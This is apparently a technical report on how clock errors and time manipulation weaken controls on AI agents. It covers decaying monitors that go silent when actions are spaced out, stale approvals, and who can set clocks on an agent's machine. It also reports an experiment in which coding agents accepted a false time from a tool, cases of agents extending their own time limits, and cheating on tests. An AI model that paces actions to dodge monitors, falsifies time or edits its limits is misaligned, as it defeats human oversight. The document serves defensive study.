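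| Seconds between actions | Runs that reached the alarm level | Median alarms per run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 of 20 | 18 |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 18 |
| 5 | 19 of 20 | 16 |
| 15 | 14 of 20 | 4 |
| 30 | 5 of 20 | 0 |
| 60 | 1 of 20 | 0 |
| 150 or more | 0 of 20 | 0 |

The agent took the same actions in every row. With gaps of a second or less, the score reached the alarm level and stayed there for the rest of the run. With gaps of a minute or more, the monitor almost never raised an alarm, however many errors the agent made.

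Modgil gives an approximate condition for the constant alarm:

average rise per action ≥ (1 − 2^(−Δt/150)) × (0.7 − 0.10)

The right-hand side is how much a score at the alarm level fades between two actions. It is about 0.004 for a gap of 1.53 seconds and 0.145 for a gap of 60 seconds. In the recordings, the score rose by an average of between 0.015 and 0.036 per action. That is several times the loss over the shorter gap, so the score climbs, but at most a quarter of the loss over the longer one. The formula gives the right order of magnitude, but it predicted the exact range in which the monitor changed behaviour for only eight of the 20 runs.

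Modgil measured how fast a real agent acts by timing five debugging runs of a simple agent that used GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model. The median gap between actions was 1.53 seconds across 65 measurements, and the longest was about 16 seconds. At that pace the alarm is on most of the time. In one live run, it was on for 25 of 32 actions.

This result doesn't apply to coding agents in general. The first version of the paper suggested that it did, but Modgil corrected this in the second. A companion study found that a commercial harness with more capable models acted more slowly, and its shorter sessions didn't give the monitor enough evidence for the score to reach its maximum. Modgil also expects the monitor to be silent while an agent waits for human approval or a long software build, but hasn't measured this.

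The clock was correct in all of these cases. The designer had chosen a 150-second half-life to suit human timescales, and it didn't suit the agent's pace. A monotonic clock would not help, because 60 real seconds would still pass between actions. A wrong clock could add to the problem. If the monitor used the wall clock and that clock jumped forward by an hour, the score would decay for 24 half-lives and lose practically all the evidence.

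### Counting steps instead of seconds

For comparison, Modgil tested a monitor that counts actions. It adds 1 to its score for an error, subtracts 0.10 for every action, never goes below zero, and raises an alarm at 1 or more:

new score = max(0, old score + error − 0.10)

The step-counting monitor's formula does not use elapsed time, so in all 20 recordings, changing the gap between actions did not change which actions triggered alarms. But the monitor was not very selective, typically raising 26 alarms per run in runs of 25 to 59 actions. A simple error counter that decayed with elapsed time failed in the same two ways as the emotional model, which suggests that the time-based decay caused the failures.

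Modgil recommends raising an alarm only when the score crosses 0.7 from below, and not again until it has fallen below 0.5. This reduced the alarms to between zero and three per run at every pace. It stops the constant alarm, but a score that never reaches 0.7 still raises no alarm at all. The alarms also didn't match the moments when people would have intervened, though Modgil could test this on only one recording, and in the earlier study three trained reviewers had agreed on those moments only slightly more often than chance.

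*One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026), which tests monitors that count an agent's steps, notes that a rule about freshness in physical time needs timestamps rather than step counts. An agent that waits two hours for a reply may take only one step, but the information it had before the wait is now two hours older.

### Approvals that are out of date when the agent acts

A safety check has the same problem if the situation changes between the check and the action. In *Approved Too Late*, Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026) studied systems that adjust themselves automatically, such as a network that changes its radio settings to avoid interference. A controller proposes actions, a language model approves or rejects them, and the system carries out the approved ones. The model takes time to answer, so an action that was right to approve may no longer be right when the system carries it out.

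The researchers used five simulators, each with a fixed rule that defined an acceptable action. They recorded each proposed action and applied the rule twice, once to the conditions at the time of the check and once to the conditions several steps later. Most results are for a delay of eight steps, which is two seconds if a system takes a step every 0.25 seconds.

After eight steps, the verdict had changed for 5.3% to 48.4% of all proposed actions, depending on the simulator. These figures include rejected actions that had become acceptable. In two simulators, the share was already close to 48% after one step, so a faster model would hardly have helped.

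The proposed remedy, the Freshness-Bounded Shield, gives each approval its own lifetime:

lifetime in steps = distance from the limit / recent change per step

Each approval has a maximum length, so a calm period can't produce an endless one. Suppose the network is allowed to lose at most 10% of its messages, currently loses 6%, and its loss rate has recently changed by one percentage point per step. The approval then lasts four steps. If the action would happen after eight steps, the shield blocks it and the system uses a fallback, such as a safe default setting.

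The table gives the share of correct approvals that were wrong eight steps later.

| Simulated system | Without the shield | With the shield |
|---|---|---|
| Wireless sensor network | 24.0% | 0% |
| Cloud resource management | 24.7% | 0% |
| Self-repairing online marketplace | 13.8% | 1.8% |
| Object detection | 6.8% | 0% |
| Job dispatch | 3.4% | 0.6% |

These percentages don't prove that the shield is useful, because one that blocked nearly everything would also score well. The researchers checked the shield's effect on performance only in the sensor network, where the average reward was −960 with or without it. A fixed deadline for every approval lowered the reward to −1,200. This is some evidence that one expiry time for all approvals is a poor choice when conditions change at varying speeds.

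The fixed rule, not a language model, gave the approvals in this test. In a separate test on the sensor network, four language models acted as the judge, and between 11.5% and 36.8% of the actions they approved were unacceptable eight steps later. Some of those approvals may have been wrong from the start. The models were small or old, including GPT-4o mini and a one-billion-parameter Llama model. The researchers didn't test the shield with any of them. The shield can also fail if conditions change more abruptly than they did recently.

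Shraga and colleagues propose that every approval should record the action and conditions that the judge checked, when the system observed those conditions, when the approval expires or needs another check, and what to do instead. The information's age must be measured from the observation, because the information ages while the model produces its answer.

The shield therefore needs a reliable measure of age. If one machine records the observation and another carries out the action, they have to compare wall clocks, and small errors matter much more than they do for access tokens. With steps of 0.25 seconds, if the second machine's clock were two seconds slow, an approval that is eight steps old would look new.

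If the system checks again just before an action, there is less need to estimate how long an approval stays valid. Saha requires this second check when an agent resumes after a person has approved an action. If an operator has activated the emergency stop in the meantime, the system refuses the action despite the approval. A short gap remains between the second check and the action. Saha recommends a deadline for this gap, which also requires a clock.

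## Who can set the clock on an agent's machine

A harness that enforces a deadline gets the time from its operating system. The operating system depends on hardware, a host machine or a time server, and somebody controls each of these. An outsider has to forge messages to change a clock, but an administrator can set it directly. Some agents have administrator rights on their own machines, for example because they need to install software.

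### From the operating system to the cloud provider

On Linux, a program needs the CAP_SYS_TIME privilege to set the wall clock. The administrator account has this privilege by default, and Windows also reserves the right to set the clock mainly for administrators. An agent running under an ordinary user account therefore can't change the system clock, but one with full administrator rights can, and it can also change which time servers the machine uses. Even without those rights, an agent that can edit a program can change the time that program sees. A time check on the agent's own machine is reliable only if the agent can neither set the clock nor edit the check.

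Many operators run agents in containers, which are groups of programs that the operating system separates from the rest of the machine. A container has its own files but normally shares the host's wall clock. Linux can give a container a different starting point for its monotonic clock, but not a different date. By default, the container software Docker withholds the privilege to set the clock, so even an agent with administrator rights inside its container cannot change the date. If the operator grants that privilege, the agent can change the date for the host and every other container on it. The operator therefore has to trust the host's administrators and any container with this privilege.

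A virtual machine has its own operating system and wall clock, so an agent with administrator rights can change that clock without affecting the host. The hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, supplies the time when the machine starts. It can also pause the machine without the programs inside noticing, and after a ten-minute pause the machine's clock may be ten minutes slow.

Snapshots can cause much larger errors. A snapshot is a saved copy of a running machine, and an operator might use one to start many agents from the same prepared state. A machine restored from a two-day-old snapshot may resume with its clock two days behind and accept credentials that expired yesterday. With an error this large, ntpd would exit, and it would correct the clock only if restarted with the option that in 2012 allowed clocks to be set to the year 2000. A safer approach is to get the time from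 a trusted source after every restore and refuse requests until the clock is right.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft also offer their cloud customers a time service inside the data centre, which avoids attacks that depend on the public internet. But the same company then controls both the hypervisor and the time service, so comparing the times they give doesn't protect a customer against the provider. That protection requires a time source the provider doesn't control.

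### The clock in a TPM chip

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a security chip that stores keys where ordinary software can't read them. It also has a clock that can limit when a key works. For example, an operator could let an agent's machine use a signing key for one hour.

Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module Library Part 1* (2019) defines two time values. "Time" is the number of milliseconds since the timing circuit was last powered on, and software can't set it. "Clock" advances with Time, but the chip saves it so it survives a restart. Software with the right authorisation can set Clock forward. The only way to set it back is to install a new owner, which resets it to zero.

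As long as nobody physically attacks the chip, nobody can forge a timestamp from the past, and an expired key generally stays expired. However, a key with a short lifetime can become valid again after a sudden power cut, because Clock returns to its last saved value and can repeat more than an hour. The chip may save Clock only about every 70 minutes, since frequent saving could wear out its memory. It sets a warning flag when Clock may have gone back, and it also counts restarts.

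The chip can't guarantee that a key will expire on time, because its clock may run up to 15% fast or slow, and software with the right authorisation can adjust the rate by up to 15% more. The Trusted Computing Group puts the worst combined error at 32.5%. If the clock ran slow by that much, a one-hour permission would last about 89 minutes. The error is more than 20,000 times the 15 parts per million that NTP allows for an ordinary computer clock.

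Someone who controls the machine may also be able to keep a key from expiring. The specification suggests a stricter policy that limits both time and restarts, such as 20 minutes or two reboots. On a managed network, servers can also refuse a machine whose Clock is far from the real time.

An attacker with the right authorisation can instead set Clock far into the future. Keys then expire early, so the system fails closed, but the operator can't set Clock back without installing a new owner. The aircraft receivers that would not go back to the correct time had the same problem.

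The chip doesn't keep track of the date by itself either. If a machine is off for a weekend, Clock is about two days behind until software sets it forward. The operator therefore has to trust that software and its time source.

### Why SGX enclaves lost trusted time

Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) let part of a program run in an enclave, an area of memory that even the operating system can't read or change. An operator could put an expiry check in an enclave so that an agent with administrator rights couldn't edit the check. But the check would have to get the time from outside the enclave, which has no clock of its own.

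Intel originally offered a trusted-time function that let enclaves enforce time limits on offline machines, which couldn't reach a time server. A special enclave supplied the time, which it got from a separate management processor in the computer. Almost no servers have that processor, and Intel confirms that enclaves on servers can't use the special enclave.

Intel later removed the function from Linux desktops and laptops as well, starting with version 2.9 of its Linux development kit, apparently without giving an official reason. Intel's *Unable to find Alternatives to Monotonic Counter Application Programming Interfaces (APIs)*, last reviewed in August 2021, lists the functions as still available on Windows 10. For Linux servers, it notes that some cloud providers use a remote time source and refers developers to the TPM's clock.

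Both alternatives send the time through the part of the program outside the enclave. The operating system controls that part and can delay even a signed reply. *TriHaRd* (Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues, 2025) discusses a system called T3E that limits this problem. T3E gets timestamps from a TPM and lets the enclave use each one only a fixed number of times. If the operating system holds back the next timestamp, the enclave runs out of uses and stops.

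That number is hard to choose. According to *An Open-source Implementation and Security Analysis of Triad's TEE Trusted Time Protocol* (2025), it depends on the program, the workload and the hardware. The enclave stops during normal work if the number is too low, but a number that is too high lets an attacker make the enclave rely on an old time for longer.

### What AMD's Secure TSC adds

An enclave could also measure time with the processor's timestamp counter (TSC), a number that increases at a fixed rate. Enclaves had to get this value through the operating system in the first version of SGX, but can read it directly in the second. Even so, the operating system can interrupt the enclave and change the counter before the enclave resumes, and a hypervisor can shift or rescale the value that a virtual machine sees.

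AMD's SEV-SNP protects a whole virtual machine from its hypervisor, and Secure TSC extends that protection to the time stamp counter. Dadhania (2023), in *Secure TSC for AMD SEV-SNP guests*, explained that without Secure TSC, a malicious hypervisor could make time appear to run backwards or far too fast. With it, the virtual machine gets the counter's settings from a separate AMD security processor over an encrypted channel. According to the change notes in the Linux kernel's *x86/sev* code, the hypervisor can't alter those settings after the virtual machine has started.

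The hypervisor might still intercept the machine's attempts to read the counter. *x86/sev* (Dadhania, 2025), a later change to Linux, specifies that the virtual machine should then shut down rather than use a value it can't rely on. Intel's equivalent technology, TDX, likewise produces an error if the hypervisor has shifted the counter.

### A protected counter doesn't give the date

An operating system can turn a counter into a date with the formula

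date = starting date + (count now − count at start) / counts per second

Suppose the counter runs at 2.9 billion counts per second and the starting time was 12:00:00 today. If the count has since risen by 10.44 trillion, 3,600 seconds have passed and it is 13:00:00.

Secure TSC protects the counter and its settings, but the starting date and time must come from elsewhere. If the starting time is ten minutes slow, the clock will stay ten minutes slow even if the counter is accurate. A thirty-minute timeout would still last thirty minutes, but a token that expires at 12:05 would be accepted until 12:15. To correct the clock without trusting the host, the virtual machine needs an authenticated time source, such as a server that supports NTS.

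The counter's rate can also be wrong without an attack. A 2025 Linux kernel fix, *x86/sev*, makes Linux calculate the frequency more accurately in virtual machines with Secure TSC, where the reported frequency typically differed from the true one by about 0.2%. Without other corrections, an error of that size adds up to almost three minutes a day and would exceed the five-minute Kerberos tolerance in less than two days.

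Secure TSC has a more basic limitation for an operator worried about the agent itself, because it protects a virtual machine from its host but not from administrators inside the machine. An agent with administrator rights can set the wall clock to another date without changing the counter.

### Enclaves that check each other's clocks

Recent research uses several machines to try to give SGX enclaves a trustworthy date. In an earlier design, Triad, an enclave treats its clock as unreliable after every interruption. It then gets the time from an enclave on another machine or, if that fails, from a remote time server. When the enclaves' clocks differ, they adopt the latest time, so one fast clock can set all the others ahead of the real time.

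Bettinger and colleagues designed TriHaRd to prevent this:

1. Each enclave sets its clock from a remote time server whose identity it can verify. It measures the counter's rate over a long period, such as 100 seconds, so that a short network delay has little effect.
2. The enclave treats its clock as suspect after every interruption. It also does so after about 1.5 seconds without one, because an attacker could otherwise avoid the checks by not interrupting it.
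3. It compares its clock with those of enclaves on other machines. Enough of them must agree with it, and they must also report that its clock agrees with theirs. It never copies their time.
4. Until these checks succeed, it gives programs no time at all.

The design tolerates attackers on fewer than half of the machines, so a group of three can include one malicious machine. In a test with one malicious machine, that machine's clock under Triad lost 93 milliseconds every second. At that rate, its error would exceed the Kerberos tolerance in about 54 minutes. Under TriHaRd, the attacked clock stayed within 130 microseconds of the correct time but was available only 60% of the time. The clocks on the other two machines were available 99.98% of the time.

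The attack tests ran all three enclaves on one physical server and simulated the changes to the counter, so they don't show how well the defence would work across a real data centre. The design also relies on the remote time server for the date, so all three enclaves could agree on the wrong date. An attacker who controlled a cloud provider's hypervisors could control more than half of the machines.

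TriHaRd is designed to keep clocks within about a millisecond, which is far more accurate than most controls on agents need. It is useful mainly when the operator doesn't trust the company that runs the machines. If the concern is an agent with too many rights, moving the check to another machine is simpler.

### Agents that changed their own time limits

In 2024, the company Sakana AI reported that its research agent had tried to extend a time limit when its experiments ran too long. The limit seems to have been in the experiment code, which the agent was supposed to edit. The company recommended isolating such agents from the rest of the system.

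Agents also look for information about their limits. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) cites a 2026 investigation into agents, apparently from OpenAI's internal runs, that had used an outside signal to find out when their runs would end. Learning the end time is different from changing a timer, but an agent that knows when a check will happen could act on that knowledge.

Newer models still cheat on tests. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, detected a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested on the same harness. That rate is for cheating in general, so it doesn't show how often agents interfere with timers.

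The Sakana case shows that an agent may try to change a limit if it has access and the change helps it finish. It doesn't show that the agent understood the limit as a safeguard or wanted to escape supervision. NIST sets aside what the model understood when it defines cheating, because a test's validity depends on whether the solution goes against the evaluator's intent. Operators can treat time limits the same way, because a limit that the agent can edit is unreliable whatever the agent's motive.

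### Where the deciding clock should sit

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested whether agents could work for a requested length of time. Each agent worked in a container, and a supervisor program outside the container started a monotonic timer when the task arrived and stopped it when the session ended. The agent could check the time but couldn't see or change the recorded duration.

The supervisor also enforced a hidden cutoff at twice the longest duration requested for each task, which stopped 41 of the 1,991 runs in the main test. In the other runs, the agents decided when to finish. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of its runs, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 did so in only 4%. An instruction to stop after an hour therefore can't replace a timer that stops the agent.

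The best place for the clock depends on the control. For a timeout, the best clock is that of a supervisor that the agent can't edit and that can stop the agent's container. For a credential, it is the clock of the service that the agent wants to use. An agent that sets its own clock back can't extend a token if the service checks the expiry against a different clock. Similarly, a second machine can add its own timestamp to each log entry when it arrives.

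Heartbeat credentials are harder to protect because a parent agent that can set its own clock can sign heartbeats for future periods. A separate program running on a machine the parent can't administer could sign the heartbeats instead, and stop signing when the parent stops.

A clock that the agent can't change can still be wrong, and the agent may have more permissions than the operator realises. For example, an agent that manages a company's cloud account may be able to change the supervisor's machine as well as its own. The operator would then need to run the supervisor under a separate account that the agent can't use.

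## An experiment that gave three coding agents the wrong time

An agent can have the wrong date even when every clock on its machine is right, because its model can't read a clock directly. The model learns the date from text, such as a line in its instructions, a message from the user, a file or the output of a tool. In *Ring-0 by Default* (October 2026), Li, Huang and colleagues at Nankai and Tsinghua universities reported that three coding agents ignored a false date in a note but accepted a false time from a tool.

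### How a model learns the date

Without a date in its input, a model relies on its training to estimate the date. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* that models trained to follow instructions place the current year within one year of the end of their training data. Their estimates therefore fall further behind the longer they stay in use.

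Companies correct this by putting the date in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's first message. *Dating the Model* (Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's servers add the date for GPT-5.1 without showing it to the user. Anthropic's *System prompts* stated that the Claude apps supplied the date at the start of every conversation. Those prompts don't apply to programs that call Claude directly, so the developer of a harness has to supply the date or let the model look it up. A date supplied at the start becomes wrong if a session runs past midnight or somebody resumes it a week later.

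A date in the prompt changes some of a model's behaviour but not all of it. When van Adrichem and colleagues tested a model with 351 years, it stated the year given in the prompt 94.6% of the time. But the year implied by its choice between past and future verbs matched the prompt only 1.7% of the time.

The date can also affect tasks that don't depend on it. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues changed only the date in the system prompt, one model's score on a set of maths problems varied by 14 percentage points between the best and worst days of 2024. No date was consistently better, so they advise people who run benchmarks to remove the date or keep it constant, but that doesn't suit an agent that has to meet deadlines.

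An error in the model's date and an error in the computer's clock affect different controls. Suppose a company forbids changes to its website until 9:00 on Monday. It is Sunday and the computer's clock is right, but a tool gives the model Tuesday's date. A program that checks the clock will still block the change. If the only control is an instruction in the model's prompt to wait, the model may go ahead. If instead the clock is two days fast and the model has the right date, the program will allow the change, while the model may still wait. A server that checks a token's expiry uses its own clock, so an error in the model's date doesn't affect that check.

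### The test

Li and colleagues took 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks and looked for the equivalent of each in coding agents. One was the system clock, which programs can read but ordinarily can't set. They found that agents had no equivalent, because the date reaches the model as text and anyone who can add to that text might change it. They note that earlier classifications of attacks on agents had no category for time.

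They identified three kinds of decision that could go wrong:

- **Validity.** A false date can make an expired certificate or credential look valid.
- **Rules tied to a date.** A false date can make an agent act before a ban on changes has ended.
- **The order of events.** Wrong times in the record of a session would put actions in the wrong order.

The agents were Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. All three used the same OpenAI model, gpt-6.1-sol, so any difference between them would have come from the harness or chance. Each run started in a new container with no internet connection. The agent received its task on the command line and worked without further human input.

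The researchers tested a false date in a note on two tasks. One was to renew a certificate, and the other involved a change freeze, a period in which an organisation forbids changes to a system. They ran each task five times with each of the three agents, for a total of 30 runs. They also used a tool to give each agent a false time in five runs and the true time in another five.

| What the agent received | Runs | Result |
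|---|---|---|
| A false date in a note | 30 | No agent acted on the false date |
| A false time from a tool | 15 | The agent accepted it every time |
| The true time from a tool | 15 | The agent used the correct date every time |

In the control runs, where the tool gave the true time, the agents used its answer correctly. The wrong date in the other 15 runs therefore came from the tool's false answer, not from general confusion about dates.

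The result for the tool counts how often an agent accepted the false time. It doesn't count certificates wrongly left to expire or changes made during a freeze. Li and colleagues state that they report no success rates for attacks.

The timestamps in the session transcripts followed the computer's clock in all 15 runs the researchers checked, so a false time from a tool didn't change the recorded order of events. An agent could still change that order by rewriting its transcript. An investigator could find the false time afterwards by comparing the tool's answer with the timestamp beside it.

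### Why the agents ignored the note and believed the tool

The agents ignored the note because they ran "date", a standard command that prints the computer's clock time. The clock was right, so the false date had no effect. The harness didn't require this check. Li and colleagues attribute the result to the model's behaviour, so an operator can't count on it as they could on a check in code.

When the false time came from a tool, the agents didn't compare it with another source. The experiment doesn't establish why, but one plausible reason is that a model treats a note as likely to be old and a tool's output as current. The "date" command is also a tool, and its output reaches the model as text like any other. The agents may therefore have trusted a tool's output for the time in both cases.

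A study of conversational assistants gives some support for this explanation. In *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave five models a tool for reading the current date. Four of the models called the tool in 93.5% of their replies when the user's message contained no date, but in only 17.9% when it included the date. The date in those messages was correct, so the study doesn't show that the models would have believed a false one.

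A coding agent can at least choose to run "date", but many other agents can't run commands. For example, an agent that handles refunds might have only two tools, one for looking up orders and one for getting the time. If the time is a week behind, the agent may approve refunds after the deadline, and it has nothing to compare the time with. A second time tool would help only if it used a different clock and the agent called it.

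A tool that runs on a server with a slow clock gives the same kind of false time that an attacker could supply, and the model has no more evidence that the time is wrong.

Running "date" also protects only against false text. If the computer's clock is wrong, the command returns the wrong time. An agent that checked the clock on a machine affected by the Navy's time server error in 2012 could have replaced a correct date with one in 2000.

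### How far the results apply

Five runs of each combination are too few to give a precise rate. Li and colleagues calculated a 95% confidence interval, the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. When all n runs have the same outcome, the lower end of their interval is

n / (n + 1.96²)

For five runs out of five, this is 5 / 8.84, or 0.57, so an agent that accepts a false time in only 57% of cases could still have accepted it in all five runs. The researchers therefore claim only that they saw no exception in five runs.

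Combining the three agents' runs gives a lower limit of 80% for how often an agent accepts the tool's time. For the 30 runs with a note, the same method gives an upper limit of 11% for how often an agent acts on the false date. Both limits assume that the three agents behave alike, and the second also assumes that the two tasks are equally difficult.

Using a single model is probably a more serious limitation, because models differ greatly in how they handle dates. The fifth model in the study by Su and colleagues called the date tool only once in 42 replies when the message gave no date. A coding agent built on a model like that might well have treated the note as correct.

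The agents also worked without a person present. In ordinary use, somebody might notice a wrong date or refuse to approve an action that depended on it. The researchers tested one version of each product (Claude Code 2.1.289, Codex CLI 0.160.0 and Gemini CLI 0.62.0), and later versions may supply the date differently.

Li and colleagues put a trusted clock in the lowest of three priority groups, below the ability to undo an agent's actions and a log that the agent can't change. They ranked problems by how many missing or altered mechanisms each one covers, not by likely harm. The low ranking still seems reasonable for deliberate attacks. The note had no effect, so an attacker would need to control a tool's answers, and could then mislead the agent about much more than the time.

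### Moving the time check out of the model

Li and colleagues propose that the harness should supply the time through a channel that the model can't override, and should itself apply any rule about time. They base this on the reference monitor, which Anderson (1972) recommended to the US Air Force in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* for computers shared by people with different levels of clearance. The main danger was a malicious user with legitimate access to the machine. A reference monitor checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the user may do.

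Anderson set three requirements for such a mechanism. The table applies them to a rule against changing a website before a freeze ends.

| Requirement | If the rule is in the model's instructions | If the harness applies the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can tamper with it | A false time from a tool can change the decision | The agent must have no way to change the rule, the check or the clock |
| It always runs | The model may forget the rule or not look up the date | The check must cover every way of changing the website |
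| It is small enough to test completely | Nobody can test a model's response to every possible input | The check only has to compare two times |

A rule in the model's instructions fails all three. The model receives the rule and the tool's answer as parts of the same input, so the answer can undermine even the most carefully worded rule.

Moving the rule to the harness doesn't by itself satisfy the requirements. If the harness checks the time when the agent uses a publishing tool, but the agent can also change the website from the command line, the check doesn't always run. Anderson argued that any program exempt from the check becomes part of the security mechanism and has to meet the same standards. This would apply to a maintenance script that can change the website during a freeze.

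The same reasoning applies to whatever sets the harness's clock. Li and colleagues call for a monotonic clock that the agent can't write to, together with authenticated time synchronisation. The harness needs the synchronised date to determine when Monday begins. This makes the third requirement harder to meet, because the software that sets the clock is far larger than the few lines of code that compare two times.

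The researchers didn't test their proposal, but Su and colleagues provide evidence that supplying the correct time isn't always enough. In their study, a user had booked an appointment, such as a health check on 6 May, then returned to the conversation a month or more after it and asked how to plan the evening. Many replies told the user to prepare for the old appointment. Of 346 replies from models that showed their reasoning, 116 noted that the date had passed and still treated the appointment as upcoming.

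The researchers tried several ways to help the models, and the table shows three of them. Each row compares the same situations with and without that help.

| Help given to the model | Mistaken replies without help | Mistaken replies with help |
|---|---|---|
| The current date in the user's message | 71 of 118 | 28 of 118 |
| A reading from the date tool, already in the model's input | 73 of 124 | 32 of 124 |
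| A statement that the appointment's date had passed | 73 of 123 | 0 of 123 |

The models made this mistake much less often when they had the date, and never when software had done the comparison for them. They also avoided it in all 69 replies where the user asked for an answer as of a stated date a month after the appointment, so a model can make the comparison itself when the request draws attention to the date. These were conversations in Chinese about invented appointments, so the rates may not apply to coding agents. The results still give some support to the second part of the proposal by Li and colleagues, that the harness should decide whether a deadline has passed. In a change freeze, the harness could tell the model that the freeze is still in force and block any change the model attempts.

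Some decisions about time don't fit a fixed rule. An agent may have to judge whether a price list is too old to use, or choose the expiry date for a new certificate. The harness can supply the correct date, but the model still has to reason from it, and it can make a mistake even when it knows that a date has passed. When Su and colleagues told the models that the date of an appointment had passed, 102 of 189 replies contained wording associated with a completed appointment, although nothing in the record showed whether the user had gone.

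## Which controls fail silently when the clock is wrong

The same clock error can make one control block everything and another permit too much. The table compares seven controls, and its slow and fast clocks are wrong by a constant amount. Effects marked with a dagger (†) follow from the control's definition, and the others come from the case in the last column. The rows for rate limits and timeouts assume that the software uses the wall clock, because a monotonic clock would prevent those failures.

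| Control | Whose clock decides | Slow clock | Fast clock | Sudden jump | Would anyone notice? | Case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry | The verifier's | Accepts expired credentials† | Refuses valid credentials | Forward: refuses valid credentials. Back: may accept ones it had refused† | Fast: yes. Slow: no† | The airliner whose clocks jumped forward by years |
| Timestamp freshness | The receiver's, compared with the sender's | Accepts old messages; refuses new ones if the error exceeds the tolerance† | Refuses new messages if the error exceeds the tolerance† | Refuses new messages | Only if the error exceeds the tolerance† | Failed logins after the Navy's servers gave the year 2000 |
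| Heartbeat | The service's, compared with the parent agent's | Stopped agents keep access for longer | Running agents lose access | Same as a slow or fast clock from then on† | Fast: yes†. Slow: only if the service refuses heartbeats from the future† | Deochake's test of a service with a wrong clock |
| Rate limit | The limiter's | No effect† | No effect† | Forward: restores the allowance early†. Back: may block the agent† | Forward: no†. Back: yes† | None. Cloudflare's leap-second failure came from the same kind of subtraction |
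| Timeout | The harness's | No effect† | No effect† | Forward: stops the run early†. Back: lets it run too long | Forward: yes†. Back: only if somebody is waiting† | A fault in Go's early timers |
| Time-of-day rule | That of the program applying the rule | Permitted hours start and end late† | Permitted hours start and end early† | Can open or close the permitted hours at once† | Only if somebody needs the lost hours† | None. Coding agents accepted a false time from a tool, but nobody counted breaches of a rule |
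| Order of log entries | That of each machine writing to the log | Its events look too early† | Its events look too late† | Times repeat or go missing† | Only by comparison with another clock† | None |

### Why refusals bring complaints

Only one of the slow-clock effects in the table is supported by evidence, which came from a test. In the two real incidents where a wrong clock affected access, the Navy's and the airliner's, people noticed because systems refused them access.

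An expired credential that still works doesn't interrupt anyone's work the way a refusal does, so silent failures could be more common and still go unreported. The lack of reported cases is therefore weak evidence that slow clocks do little harm.

When time lifts a restriction instead of ending a permission, the silent failure comes from a clock that is ahead, because the restriction ends too early. Selvi's attack on the browser rule worked this way.

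A required wait between two actions can also fail silently. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a service that checks an agent's tool calls against a customer's rules before they reach the tool. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) describes these checks as running outside the agent's code. Some rules depend on the agent's earlier actions in a session. One in AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* forbids a transfer of funds if the agent completed another within the last minute. If the clock jumped forward by a minute after the first transfer, the agent could make the second immediately, and nobody would have a reason to complain. A constant clock error would cancel out, as it does in a rate limit.

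Refusals can also go unnoticed. Suppose an agent works under two rules based on AWS's examples. It may make at most three transfers in any five minutes, and it may make a transfer only if it has looked up the account balance in the last five minutes. It looks up the balance at 12:00 and makes transfers at 12:01, 12:02 and 12:03. The clock then jumps ten minutes forward, and at 12:04 the agent attempts a fourth transfer:

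- The three earlier transfers now seem to be 11 to 13 minutes old, so the limit no longer blocks a fourth.
- The balance lookup seems to be 14 minutes old, so the other rule refuses the transfer.
- The agent looks up the balance again and makes the transfer.

The clock error caused a refusal, but the agent dealt with it in one step. A refusal leads to a complaint only if a person sees it, and developers design agents to recover from errors on their own. An operator who relies on complaints may therefore receive fewer from agents than from human users.

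An agent might be able to exceed this limit even when the clock is right. AWS warns that the caller chooses the session's identifier and can reset the count by starting a new session. AWS's rule for one-use approvals is less exposed to clock errors. An approval ends after an hour or when the agent completes a transfer, whichever comes first. If the clock lost time during that hour, an unused approval would last too long, but the agent still couldn't use it for a second transfer.

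Conversely, a very slow clock is easy to notice with Kerberos, or with tokens that have a start date, because the verifier also rejects new users.

### Causes and sizes of error

| Cause | Size of the error | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Honest fault | Twelve years at the Navy's time servers; 10 milliseconds or less at the two NIST sites | Users and network operators in the Navy's case, laboratory staff in NIST's |
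| Network attacker, in laboratory tests | From 500 seconds to ten years | Only the researchers |
| False satellite signal | Hours to years on aircraft | Crews and engineers; Boeing's monitoring program also recorded time errors |
| Malicious host, in a laboratory test | 93 milliseconds more every second | Only the researchers |
| Misleading tool, in an experiment | Chosen by the researchers | None of the agents |

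The real incidents produced clock errors of either a second or less, or hours or more. None produced an error of a few minutes, the size that matters most for short-lived credentials. Researchers have produced such errors deliberately, so they are technically possible.

Accidents may rarely produce such errors, or they may produce them without anyone noticing. The 2015 scan that found 1.7 million time servers wrong by at least ten seconds makes the second explanation plausible, but it doesn't show that these errors caused any system to accept an expired credential. An attacker can choose the size of the error, and a change of a few minutes would attract less attention than one of twelve years.

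### Accepting credentials without knowing the time

Sometimes a device knows that it has lost the time, for example because it restarted and its clock has no battery. It must then either refuse every credential with an expiry date or accept some that may have expired. *Raytime* (Amsüss, 2024), a draft submitted to the IETF, proposes a way to accept such credentials while limiting the harm.

The draft's example is a scientific instrument in a valley without phone reception. Students visit once a week with access tokens from their university, and any repair requires switching the instrument off completely. If it rejected all tokens after a restart, the students couldn't use it until they had travelled back for a new token issued in response to a nonce from the instrument.

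In Amsüss's design, the instrument doesn't try to work out the current time. It records only the earliest time it could be, and accepts a token unless the token expired before then. The possible times form an interval with a beginning but no end, which in geometry is a ray. The instrument moves the earliest time forward in two ways:

1. It counts the time that passes while it is switched on. It counts slightly slowly, so that a fast clock doesn't make it refuse new tokens.
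2. It reads the date of issue in each token. If the university issued the token on 9 July, it must now be 9 July or later.

The instrument saves the result, since otherwise anyone could make old tokens valid again by cutting the power.

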